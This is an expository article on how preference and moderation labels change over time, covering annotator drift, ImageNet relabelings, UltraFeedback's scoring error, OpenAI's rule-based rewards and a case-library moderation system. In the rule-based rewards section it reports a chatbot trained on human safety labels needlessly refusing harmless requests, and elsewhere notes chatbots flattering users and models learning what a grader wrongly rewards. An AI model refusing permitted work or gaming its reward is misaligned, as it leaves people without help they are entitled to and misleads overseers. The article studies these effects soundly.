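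The later labels were slightly better for training models. When the researchers gave 30 labeled dialogues to the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples, its overlap with the human labels on other dialogues was 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using the earlier ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When they fine-tuned a smaller model, the later labels improved the result by less than 0.01. The comparison was also biased towards the later labels. After the annotators finished the first 30 dialogues, the researchers held a session to clear up misunderstandings, and only then did the annotators label the test dialogues. The later labels may therefore match the test set better because both follow the same clarified instructions. That would be a good reason to prefer them, but it would not show that practice had improved anyone's judgment.

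In the image study, too, the researchers attribute the changes to better judgment. In several cases the rater seems to have lowered a score after noticing a detail, such as a blindfold on a blind person. In another, the rater raised the score, and the researchers suggest this came from comparing the image with its prompt more carefully. Explanations like these can make any change look like an improvement. If the rater had become more critical, the second set of scores should have been lower overall, but the two sets had broadly similar distributions.

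Experience does not always make labels stable. The expert in Shvets's study had devised the labeling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain why the labels changed so much. In two of the three myths, the expert tended to use much the same sequence of labels each time, but to start a given label one step earlier or later.

Annotators can also get worse over time. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, a sign that they had stopped considering each tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three labeled within a minute of one another,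 and 0.65 on the 2,148 where their labels were more than a day apart.

These figures compare different people, so they don't show that anyone's own judgment changes overnight. The long gaps were also concentrated in the later batches, when the students had coursework deadlines and were paying less attention, which may explain both the delays and the lower agreement. The figure of 0.98 may be inflated, because students who labeled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together and talking, even though the software hid their labels from each other. Whatever the cause, the last labels in this project were the least reliable. If the students had relabeled the early tweets in the final weeks, keeping only the newest labels would probably have replaced careful work with careless work.

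### Asking again only about disputed items

A team with a limited budget may want to re-annotate only the items that look doubtful. Gailit and colleagues chose 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Two of the annotators scored these texts again four months later. Their scores had been only weakly correlated in the first round, but in the second the correlation was 0.68.

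Much of the apparent improvement in the annotators' agreement would have appeared even if their judgment had not changed. A text is more likely to land in the disputed group if someone happened to give it an unusual score, and unusual scores tend not to recur, an effect called regression to the mean. The same two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.63 across all 1,000 texts, so the second round brought the disputed texts back to about the usual level of agreement. Collecting difficult items into one batch can also change how people judge them. One annotator reported that after several subjective texts in a row, they began looking for signs of objectivity and may have scored the next text lower as a result.

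The bias does more damage when a team doubts the labels on only one side. Suppose people usually prefer A in 500 of 1,000 pairs and B in the other 500, and p is 0.8. The first round will produce about 500 labels for each. The team suspects there are too many labels for A, so it asks again about those 500 pairs and overwrites their labels. About 160 will switch to B, leaving 340 for A and 660 for B. The labels now favor B by almost two to one, although nobody has changed their mind. Asking again about the B labels instead would have favored A by the same margin.

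A team can guard against this mistake with a control set, a sample of items that nobody has questioned, which annotators judge again alongside the doubtful ones without knowing which are which. If the team had included 100 random B labels, about 32 of them would have switched to A, the same rate at which the A labels switched to B. The team would then know that the A labels were no less reliable than the B labels. To correct the labels, it would still need to apply the same rule to both, such as collecting a third answer wherever the first two differ.

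Gailit and colleagues mixed in 30 control texts, 14 with almost identical first scores and 16 with moderate differences. Scores changed somewhat even for texts on which the annotators had originally agreed, mostly by no more than 25 points, so a change of that size in a disputed text needs no special explanation. But the researchers chose the controls for their level of agreement, so estimating how often scores would change across the rest of the dataset would require a random sample.

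A team that has collected second ratings for only one side can undo the imbalance if it kept the first ratings and recorded why it asked for new ones.

### Judgments made after acting on an answer

In the studies so far, people judged the same material a second time without any new information. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* examined how people judge an answer after they have used it. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations on five-point scales. When they later opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked whether they would now rate it differently. Over two weeks they rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

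Most of the changes were for the worse. Trust changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of them. Where they changed, clarity ratings always fell (29 cases) and harmfulness ratings always rose (15 cases). Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and this is weak evidence because the researchers tested five qualities and eight people gave all the ratings.

Interviews suggested some reasons. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another said the repeated survey questions had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them, which made them more sceptical. In the second case, measuring the participant's attitude seems to have changed it.

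The extension matched emails to conversations by topic and shared words, so it could not detect whether anyone had followed the advice. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it. The study had no comparison group who rated their conversations again without a related event, and people may change their ratings anyway. The ten people who compared chatbot answers a second time, after three days, did not repeat about a third of their choices, though nothing relevant had necessarily happened in between.

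Where people did act on the advice, the first rating measures how good the answer looked, and the second measures how well it worked, which depends partly on luck. A sensible hotel recommendation can still lead to a bad stay. If a team overwrote first ratings with later ones, it would judge some answers by their results and the rest by how they looked. Since the later ratings tend to be lower, a reward model trained on the mixture might score travel advice below equally good answers on subjects that rarely lead to an email.

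Someone who compares two answers for a preference label usually acts on only one of them. If they chose A and were disappointed, they have learned something about A but not how B would have turned out, so their disappointment is no reason to reverse the label. A team can still use the later judgment, but should store it as a separate entry with its date, the question the person was answering, and what they had done since the first judgment.

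## Corrected labels in public datasets: ImageNet and UltraFeedback

In the repeated-judgment studies, a person could give two different answers without either being a mistake. Other labels are wrong, and sometimes nobody notices until models have been built on them. This happened with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that has been a standard test of image recognition since 2012, and with UltraFeedback, a widely used set of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4. Researchers published new ImageNet labels beside the old ones, while UltraFeedback's maintainers changed the scores in the existing file.

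### A second set of labels for ImageNet

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. The labels describe what the photographs show, so they are closer to facts than preferences are. Researchers use this set to test models, so new labels change a model's score but not the model itself.

ImageNet's creators made the original labels by searching the internet for pictures of a class and asking people whether each picture showed it. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that a label can look reasonable until someone sees the alternatives. One picture labeled "passenger car" shows a school bus. Many other pictures show several objects but have a label for only one, and a few classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

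Beyer and colleagues used image models to propose labels for each photograph. They narrowed 19 models to six whose proposals still covered 97% of the labels that five experts had given to 256 sample images. If all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review. They sent the other 24,889 images to crowdworkers, and five people judged whether each proposed label applied. The researchers combined these answers using estimates of each person's error rate. For animals, they also counted the original label as a sixth vote, because it drew indirectly on expert websites.

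The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no labels left. They published the new labels with the individual answers, so others could combine the answers differently.

Like any project that rechecks only doubtful items, this procedure can miss errors. If all the models reproduced a wrong original label, nobody checked it. That could easily happen, since most of the models had learned from ImageNet's training labels, which came from the same process as the original labels.

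### Smaller gains, nearly the same ranking

Under the new labels, a model is right if its first guess is any of the labels accepted for the image. Beyer and colleagues scored 30 models both ways. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x48d) | 85.40 | 89.11 |
| Assemble ResNet-50 | 82.76 | 87.82 |
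| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), with extra data | 82.65 | 88.19 |
| SimCLR | 76.56 | 82.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10 | 82.94 |

The new labels hardly changed the ranking of the models. Two pairs of neighbours, both in the table, swapped places, and one tie broke. But the gaps between the best models shrank a lot, with Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L falling from 0.83 points to 0.01. Each extra point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Errors in the new labels may partly explain the lower figure, because they limit how well any model can score.

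Beyer and colleagues attribute it largely to models learning patterns in how the images were labeled. Most photographs labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. The original labels scored 90.02% against the new ones, slightly below the two best models in the table.

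### Later relabelings disagree with one another

*Are we done with ImageNet?* is one of several papers that relabeled ImageNet images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had annotators choose a label for each distinct object in 10,000 of the validation images. Most recently, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, who studied the classes in related groups before labeling and drew a box around each object. The researchers found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, counting 4,150 images whose original label is not among the new ones and 1,886 that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Under the new labels, a third of all images show more than one class, compared with 15% under the labels from Beyer and colleagues.

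The ranking changed more this time. Of ten recent models, EfficientNetV2 fell from third place to fifth and DINOv3 from fifth to seventh, while SigLIP 2 rose from sixth to fourth. General-purpose models that accept images gained most, with GPT-5.4 up 5.1 points and Qwen3-VL up 6.1. EVA-02, the most accurate model on the original labels, gained 0.05 points. Some of the gains come from accepting several labels per image, but that rule applied to every model. Volkov and colleagues conclude that label quality matters more for models that rely less on supervised training. A model trained on ImageNet's labels can score higher on them by reproducing their quirks. Reward models could also score higher this way if engineers test them on labels from the process that produced their training data.

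The relabelings also differ from one another. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 against earlier label sets and against their own labels for the same images, leaving out images without a valid label. The accuracies are in percent:

| Earlier relabeling | Images | Original labels | Earlier relabeling | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 90.73 | 91.39 | 91.38 |
| A 2020 study of machine accuracy on ImageNet | 20,000 | 90.66 | 96.34 | 91.18 |
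| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 90.82 | 84.70 | 91.01 |

EVA-02 appears to nearly solve ImageNet when scored on one set of corrected labels, but on another set it does worse than it did on the original labels. The relabelers were all trying to fix the same test, and they made different decisions about which labels to accept.

The 2026 team changed its labeling guidelines during the project. It first asked annotators to label every visible object, then only those that stand out, because the first rule made the labels depend on how hard each person looked. It also added marks for toys, drawings and reflections. Annotators are now revisiting the images under the final guidelines, and the public can submit corrections, so these labels will need version numbers too.

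### UltraFeedback's scoring error

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 saw all four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Separately, it saw each answer alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

In November 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data annotation software, sorted the answers by overall score and found that some with a score of 10 had harshly negative critiques. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023), a GitHub post by an Argilla developer, reports that answers given the lowest score, 1 or less, appeared in the file with a high score, usually 10. The developer had checked a few hundred answers scored 10 and found that most were useless, judging by their critiques.

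To count the errors, a colleague ran the critiques through a program that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 records had a score of 10 but a negative critique. The program was unreliable, and rated one critique 99% positive even though it was a complaint that the chatbot had produced no output. Argilla later put the number of problem examples at about 2,000.

UltraFeedback's maintainers corrected the file at the end of December 2023 and kept its name. According to their change note, 2,628 answers had an overall score of 10, and many should have had a score of 1. If an answer's four other ratings averaged 2 or less, they changed the 10 to a 1. If the average was above 4, they kept the 10. They had the remaining answers rescored from the original critiques. They could do this only because the file held each answer's four ratings separately from its overall score, along with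 the critiques.

The 2,628 answers are about 1% of the dataset, but the error did disproportionate damage. Developers often reduce UltraFeedback to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. If four answers deserve scores of 8, 7, 6 and 1, but the last is recorded as 10, the worst answer becomes the chosen one and every pair that includes it has the wrong winner. The 1,800 suspect records are nearly 3% of the prompts.

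### Models trained before the correction

Hugging Face had already trained its chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta on these scores. It used direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model, and chose the winning responses by overall score. Argilla found the same mismatch in Zephyr's training file. Argilla also lists Tulu, another open chatbot, among the models trained on UltraFeedback by then.

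On 1 December, without waiting for the correction, Argilla released Notus, a model trained by Zephyr's method with winners chosen by the average of the four ratings. Notus beat Zephyr on one chatbot test, AlpacaEval (91.4% to 90.6%), and scored slightly lower on another, MT-Bench (7.30 to 7.34). These results do not measure the harm from the error, because averaging changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts, far more than the error could have affected. Argilla left open whether the overall scores or the averages would work better once the file was fixed.

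Choosing a winner also involves more than accuracy. *Helpful or Safe?*, a later study of UltraFeedback, argues that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, reducing several ratings to a single winner forces a choice between those values.

The error may also have affected a reward model. Cui and colleagues trained one version of UltraRM on the four ratings and another on the overall scores, adding the same human preference data to both. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that neither had trained on, the version trained on the four ratings predicted 65.2% of choices and the other predicted 62.0%. On the other three tests, the two versions were within a point. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate ratings are more precise, and that GPT-4 was more consistent when it saw all four answers together.

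If they used the scores as first released, the error is a third possible explanation. It would also fit the pattern, because the added human data came from the same sources as the other three tests and could have hidden the damage there. Anyone could check this by training the second version twice, once on the original overall scores and once on the corrected ones, with everything else unchanged.

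### Comparing results across label versions

Because ImageNet's old and new labels are both available, researchers can score any old model on each set, as long as they have the model or its saved predictions. If someone had replaced the labels in 2020 and kept the dataset's name, an earlier paper would report 87.55% for BiT-L, and a later one 89.11% for the larger ResNeXt-101. Readers would conclude that ResNeXt-101 was better by 1.6 points, although BiT-L scores higher on both sets of labels.

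This problem can arise with UltraFeedback because the same name refers to the file before and after the correction. The earlier file may still be available, since Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, gives each edit an identifier. For example, Argilla's addition to the description of Notus is edit 202633d, and the page also identifies the version before it. Someone with the right identifier can request the earlier scores, but a paper that cites only "UltraFeedback" doesn't provide it.

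The date of a training run would not show whether it used the old or corrected scores either. Zephyr's training file was a separate copy, and correcting the original does not change copies. A developer who downloaded an uncorrected copy in 2024 would still train on the old scores. ImageNet has the same problem, since other test sets, such as ImageNet-C, reuse its images and labels.

*Preference datasets for dpo*, Argilla's list of its releases, shows a clearer practice, which is to publish each revision under a new name. Argilla first released its averaged version of UltraFeedback. It then found that some prompts also appeared in TruthfulQA, a test on which it had compared Notus with Zephyr, and released a version without them. A third release paired each chosen answer with every rejected one, where the earlier versions had picked one rejected answer at random. A model's developers can therefore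 identify the version they used by name, provided nobody later edits the file behind it.

A version identifier for preference data should specify which edit of the source file was used, which scores decided the winners, how the developers formed pairs and which prompts they removed. For UltraFeedback, recording the edit but not the choice of scores would leave the winner uncertain for about half of the prompts. The record should also show which labels changed, their previous values and where the new values came from. After the UltraFeedback correction, a score of 1 could be GPT-4's original score, the result of the maintainers' rule or the result of a second scoring.

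For a test set, the identifier should also cover the scoring rule and the items scored. Beyer and colleagues scored models on 46,837 images and Volkov and colleagues on 48,114, so their percentages have different denominators. A label's definition can also change while a photograph keeps the label. The ImageNet class "ear, spike, capitulum" officially means a spike of grain, but most of its pictures show corn. Volkov and colleagues preferred to redefine such classes rather than discard the pictures.

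### When the old label was simply wrong

The case for overwriting is strongest for errors like UltraFeedback's, which could teach a reward model that an empty answer deserves 10 out of 10. If the wrong scores stay available, people may go on using them. Volkov and colleagues report that most ImageNet researchers still use the 2012 labels, six years after Beyer and colleagues published better ones. Correcting the file in place at least gives new users the right scores by default.

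Wrong labels can be kept out of training without being deleted. Beyer and colleagues divided ImageNet's training set into ten parts and predicted the labels of each part with a model trained on the other nine. They then left out the images whose label differed from the prediction, about 10% of the total. After 900 passes through the data, a ResNet-50 trained on the filtered set scored 83.3% on the new validation labels, compared with 81.6% without filtering. With 90 passes the gain was only 0.3 points, perhaps because the network had less time to memorise the errors.

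The wrong scores still help explain the behaviour of any model trained on them. If Zephyr praises a useless answer, an investigator who has only the corrected file will find low scores for similar answers and look elsewhere for the cause. With the old file, the investigator can check whether Zephyr's developers had marked such answers as winners. If they had, that wouldn't prove the error caused the behaviour, but it would justify retraining the model on corrected scores to find out.

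Corrections can also be wrong. Volkov and colleagues changed the label of one ImageNet photograph from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a snake that non-experts can barely tell apart from the viper. They confirmed the change by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Few corrections have such good evidence. In an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the team's annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer, in whole or in part, only about half the time. Automatically replacing the team's labels with GPT-4o's would have introduced many new errors.

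Even careful corrections may later be revised. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues replaced the original label with a different single label on 3,583 images. EVA-02's answers matched those replacements only 30% of the time, but matched the 2026 labels for the same images 71% of the time, so the 2026 annotators must have changed or added to a large share of the replacements. If the 2020 labels had overwritten the originals, later researchers could not have told whether a disputed label was ImageNet's own or a later correction.

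UltraFeedback's maintainers could have saved the old values with very little work. They could have corrected the overall score that most people load and kept the original in a second column, along with the reason for each change.

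## When the written policy changes: rule-based rewards and a moderation case library

Some labels are correct when annotators give them but become outdated when a company rewrites its instructions, unlike UltraFeedback's false 10s, which were wrong from the start. Tseng and colleagues call such a rewrite a "modification", as distinct from an "update", which only clarifies the instructions.

Tseng and colleagues advise managers to handle updates and modifications differently. A manager can circulate an update to everyone responsible for the project, in case somebody objects, and then send it to the annotators. A modification needs explicit approval from everyone responsible for the project, because someone will have to review, redo or discard earlier labels. They recommend considering a modification only if the current guideline is not producing the labels the project needs. They also warn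 against letting annotators save their own copies of the guideline. An annotator with an old copy will keep labeling under the old rules, so a label dated after the change may not follow the new ones.

In practice, clarifying a rule can be hard to tell apart from changing it. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by researchers at Facebook, gives an example. When bogus treatments for COVID-19 began to spread, managers clarified for content reviewers that a policy of removing posts likely to cause imminent physical harm applied to them. This counts as an update, because the rule stayed the same. But a reviewer who had left such posts up a week earlier, believing that no rule covered them, had given labels that contradict the clarified guidance. Managers usually clarify a guideline because it has confused annotators, so some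 earlier labels probably follow the wrong reading, and a sample is worth rechecking even after an update.

When a written policy changes, the simplest remedy is to relabel all the old data. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) call this often impractical in *Policy-as-Prompt*, but give no figures. Two companies have developed cheaper alternatives. OpenAI has a language model grade answers under the new rules, and the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu has people relabel only the past decisions that the new rules affect.

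### Grading answers by written rules

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a labeling problem at OpenAI that its method is meant to avoid. In one experiment, some annotators ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries. Fixing such a problem often means relabeling the comparisons or collecting new ones.

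With rule-based rewards, the team writes down what a good answer contains and has a language model check for it. The team first decides how the chatbot should respond to each kind of request. The chatbot should comply with harmless requests, refuse briefly when someone asks for help with a crime, and decline with sympathy when someone asks how to harm themselves. The team then breaks the policy into 21 true-or-false propositions about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user, or that it provides resources such as links.

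A language model called the grader reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then rank combinations of propositions. For a request that calls for a brief refusal, an answer ranks highest if it contains only an apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with forbidden content ranks lowest.

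To use these rankings in training, the researchers turn them into a score and add it to the output of an ordinary reward model, which they trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is either one of the grader's probabilities or the probability that the whole answer belongs in a given tier, such as "ideal". Each w is a weight, and there are between 18 and 23 of them, depending on the kind of response.

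To set the weights, the researchers have a language model write four answers to each request, with known merits and faults. The rules determine how these answers should rank. For each pair, the loss is zero if the better answer's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse one's. Otherwise, the loss is the amount by which that lead falls short of 1. With so few weights, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

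The researchers still labeled 518 answers by hand, marking which propositions were true of each, and used these labels to improve the grader's instructions. Because the labels record what an answer contains, not whether it is good, they remain valid when the policy changes.

### One answer under two rules

Suppose two answers to someone in crisis are equally sympathetic, but only the first includes the US hotline number. The ordinary reward model scores the first answer 2.0 and the second 1.5. The grader assigns a probability of 0.97 that the first answer provides resources and 0.02 that the second does. The other propositions have the same values for both answers.

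Under an old rule that favours resources, the first answer should lead by at least 1. It already leads by 0.5, so the weight on this proposition must add another 0.5. The proposition's probabilities for the two answers differ by 0.95, so the smallest sufficient weight is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The team then changes the rule to say that answers should not provide resources. The second answer should now lead by 1, so the weight must be −1.5/0.95, or about −1.58.

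| | Answer with the number | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability that it provides resources | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Total reward under the old rule | 2.51 | 1.51 |
| Total reward under the new rule | 0.47 | 1.47 |

The order has reversed without anyone judging either answer again. A real calculation would fit many pairs at once and adjust the other weights too. The new rule in this example resembles OpenAI's, which favors sympathetic refusals that don't list resources. Mu and colleagues rate one sample answer "less good" because it gives the number of a US suicide hotline.

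The change was easy because the grader already checked for resources. If the new rule required a hotline in the user's own country, the team would have to write a new proposition and label some answers by hand to test it. That would still be far less work than redoing the human ratings Mu and colleagues collected for comparison, which covered four answers to each of several thousand requests. The chatbot also needs more training before it follows the new rule.

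Regrading overwrites a computed number, so no human judgment is lost. A team that keeps the answers, the grader and the old rules can recalculate the old reward. Researchers in reinforcement learning also overwrite computed numbers in stored experience.

### Rules compared with human safety labels

Mu and colleagues trained one chatbot only on helpfulness labels, a second on helpfulness labels and human safety labels, and a third on helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards. Members of the team then judged the chatbots' answers to 353 requests without knowing which chatbot had produced each answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is low if either of them is low. All figures are percentages.

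| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained with rules scored 5.4 points higher than the one trained on human safety labels, entirely because the latter refused more harmless requests, including one to explain how to steal a base in baseball. But the chatbot trained on human labels never produced forbidden content, so a company that considers dangerous answers much worse than needless refusals might still choose it. The rule-trained chatbot's lead of 1.3 points over the one trained on helpfulness alone could be due to chance, since the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

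The needless refusals may have come more from how the team collected its human labels than from human judgment. The first chatbot trained on them refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad answer, so refusals won far more often than they lost in the reward model's training data. Safety labels made up only 1% of that data, but that was enough to cause the problem. The team added refusals to the data by hand and trained again, and the table shows results for the retrained chatbot. The team had discovered the problem only after finishing the reinforcement learning, whereas a faulty rule is quicker to find and fix.

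In another experiment, more directly relevant to outdated labels, the researchers trained a medium-sized chatbot with a reward model built on old safety data. The chatbot reached an F1 of 87.7 on an automatic test. When they added rule-based rewards to the same reward model, F1 rose to 94.2, close to the 94.1 the rules achieved with a reward model that had no safety labels. The share of refusals in the preferred style rose from zero to 75%. The old labels were still in the training data, but the rules outweighed them. Adding rules is much cheaper than relabeling, though the old labels keep their influence wherever no rule applies. The automatic test also relied on the same propositions as the training, so it may have missed some of the grader's mistakes.

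In OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company states that it has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

### What regrading gets wrong

The largest grader that Mu and colleagues tested was right 93.6% of the time on the 518 answers. Accuracy ranged from 99.6% for spotting threats to 82.9% for deciding whether an answer fully complied with the request. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same answers.

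The grader also tends to repeat its mistakes. Errors partly cancel when five annotators misread an instruction in different ways, but a grader that misclassifies an unusual kind of apology will probably do so in every similar answer. Regrading the whole dataset will then repeat the error throughout, and the chatbot can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

Not every mistake affects the ranking. With the largest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in about 0.3% to 1.5% of comparisons, depending on the kind of response. But the researchers had used the rule-based grading to help select the answers for this test, discarding those that didn't show the intended faults. The test was therefore less likely to include answers that confused the grader.

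Changing the grader can alter rewards as much as changing the rules. A small grader correctly judged whether an answer stated that it couldn't comply 94% of the time, a medium one 29%, and the largest 98%. A team that switched from the small grader to the medium one would have seen average accuracy over all propositions rise from 68% to 75%, even though the check for refusals was now wrong most of the time. If an answer's reward changes between two years, an investigator can find the cause only if the team has stored both versions of the grader, its instructions, the rules and the weights.

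Regrading also works only for preferences that people can put into words. OpenAI acknowledges that the method is hard to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggests using rules for definite requirements and human feedback for the rest. Much of what preference labels capture is subjective in this way, so if tastes in essays change, someone still has to collect new judgments from people.

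### Models that read the policy

Rule-based rewards apply a policy during a chatbot's training. More recently, developers have begun to give the policy text to a model each time it classifies a message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that work this way. A conventional safety classifier learns the rules from thousands of labeled examples rather than from the policy text, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. The new models take the policy as input along with the message, so a developer can change the policy by editing the text.

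OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and reports that changing its policies takes less time than retraining a classifier. The tool has used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Human labels are therefore still useful for the hardest categories, and they still have to be kept current.

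OpenAI tested the new models on moderation labels it had published in 2022. To account for changes since then, it adapted one of its policies to fit the old labels rather than changing the labels. A team can do this only if it knows which policy its old labels followed.

When a model reads the policy, even the distinction between an update and a modification becomes unreliable. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort requests from users of a music platform under several versions of the same policy text. One version had different punctuation and another was more concise. Average accuracy was 79% for both, but accuracy varied by category, and the model sorted some requests differently under the two versions. Human annotators would probably treat the two texts as the same guideline.

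Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the policy text and the reason for it. They worry that documenting every small edit would be a burden. But saving each version automatically would take very little effort, and people would then only have to write the reasons.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by not changing its decision when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 265 images, each judged under an average of seven or eight different sets of policies. Nearly all the images are acceptable under some sets and forbidden under others. Nudity, for example, may be allowed in medical education and banned on a family site. The paper also reports a policy shift score, which gives credit only when a model correctly changes its decision about the same image. GPT-5.4 was right in 67.8% of cases but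 had a policy shift score of 45.5 out of 100. Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety model, was right in 51.4% of cases but scored 1.6, so the policy had little effect on its decisions. The researchers' own model scored 72.1 after training on pairs of policies that require opposite decisions about one image.

Song and colleagues' labeling method is as useful to people who maintain datasets as the test itself. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether a weapon was real or the setting was medical, and a majority vote decided each fact. A program then applied each policy's rules to these facts to compute the labels. People who judged the images without seeing the computed labels agreed with them about 89% of the time. After a policy change, the team can rerun the program to relabel every image without looking at any of them. As with OpenAI's propositions, this fails if a new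 rule depends on a fact that nobody recorded. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the developers recompute each training label under the policy in force instead of copying the original one.

An alternative to giving a model a written policy is to show it past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two methods on posts from the social network Bluesky. For the best model, Gemini 3.5, the two methods worked almost equally well on a random sample of posts, with an F1 of 0.60 for the written policy and 0.59 for past decisions. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts that the model flagged.) But showing the model past decisions cost 2.7 times as much. Majumdar and colleagues did not test what happens when the policy changes, which they describe as an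 open question.

### A library of past decisions

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Xiaohongshu took up that question with CaseLaw, a system that moderates posts by precedent alone. They tested it on posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators rate as safe, low-risk, medium-risk or high-risk. Twenty experienced moderators labeled 50,000 posts, and 40,000 of these became the library. In each of five rounds, reviewers rechecked a random 10% of the labels, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%.

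Each case in the library contains the original post, a structured summary with quotations, the label, and the reason for the decision. It also has an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meaning) and a threshold for how similar a new post must be for the case to apply. Cases where the risk is only implied have higher thresholds, so they apply only to posts that closely resemble them.

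When a new post arrives, the system finds the 16 most similar cases. Each case whose threshold the post meets counts as one vote for that case's label, and the system applies the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, it applies the one whose cases are more similar to the post. If the post meets no case's threshold, a person decides. The policy affects decisions only through the library, so moderators can change the policy by editing cases, without retraining a model or rewriting a prompt.

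To simulate a policy change, content-safety experts wrote exemptions for sadness without hostility (such as missing a former partner), constructive views of relations between the sexes, general legal information, and factual accounts of one individual. The exemptions lowered the risk labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts without any change to the posts' text or images.

Lu and colleagues compared CaseLaw with several alternatives, including an ordinary fine-tuned model and Class-RAG, which is a fine-tuned model that is also given the policy and similar past cases. For each label, precision is the share of posts given the label that should have it, and recall is the share of posts that should have the label and were given it. The figures are percentages averaged over the four labels.

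| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points on either measure, while the other two systems lost between 11 and 14. But CaseLaw had the revised labels for the affected cases, and the paper does not state whether the researchers retrained the other two on those labels. If they didn't, much of the difference comes from having new labels, and a retrained model might have lost as little. CaseLaw's advantage would then be that it can use new labels immediately.

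### Finding the cases that a new rule affects

Checking all 40,000 cases in the library after each policy change would take too long, so moderators look for the affected cases in two ways. They collect example posts that the new rule covers and have the system find the cases with the most similar embeddings. They also search for keywords, such as the people or subjects named in the rule. Then they read the results and change the labels and reasons where necessary. The embeddings stay the same because the posts have not changed.

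Lu and colleagues don't report how many affected cases these searches find. If they simply used the revised labels, their benchmark couldn't measure the effect of missing some cases, because moderators had already marked every post to which an exemption applied. A company with a new rule would not have those marks.

Missed cases do little harm if they are scattered at random. Suppose the search misses 10% of the affected cases, and the 16 nearest neighbours that vote on a new post are all affected cases. The chance that eight or more of them still have the old label is less than one in 10,000. But a search is likely to miss cases in clusters. If none of the example posts uses a certain slang term, the search may miss a whole group of cases that use it. The nearest neighbours of a new post with the same slang would come from that group, and they would all vote with their old labels.

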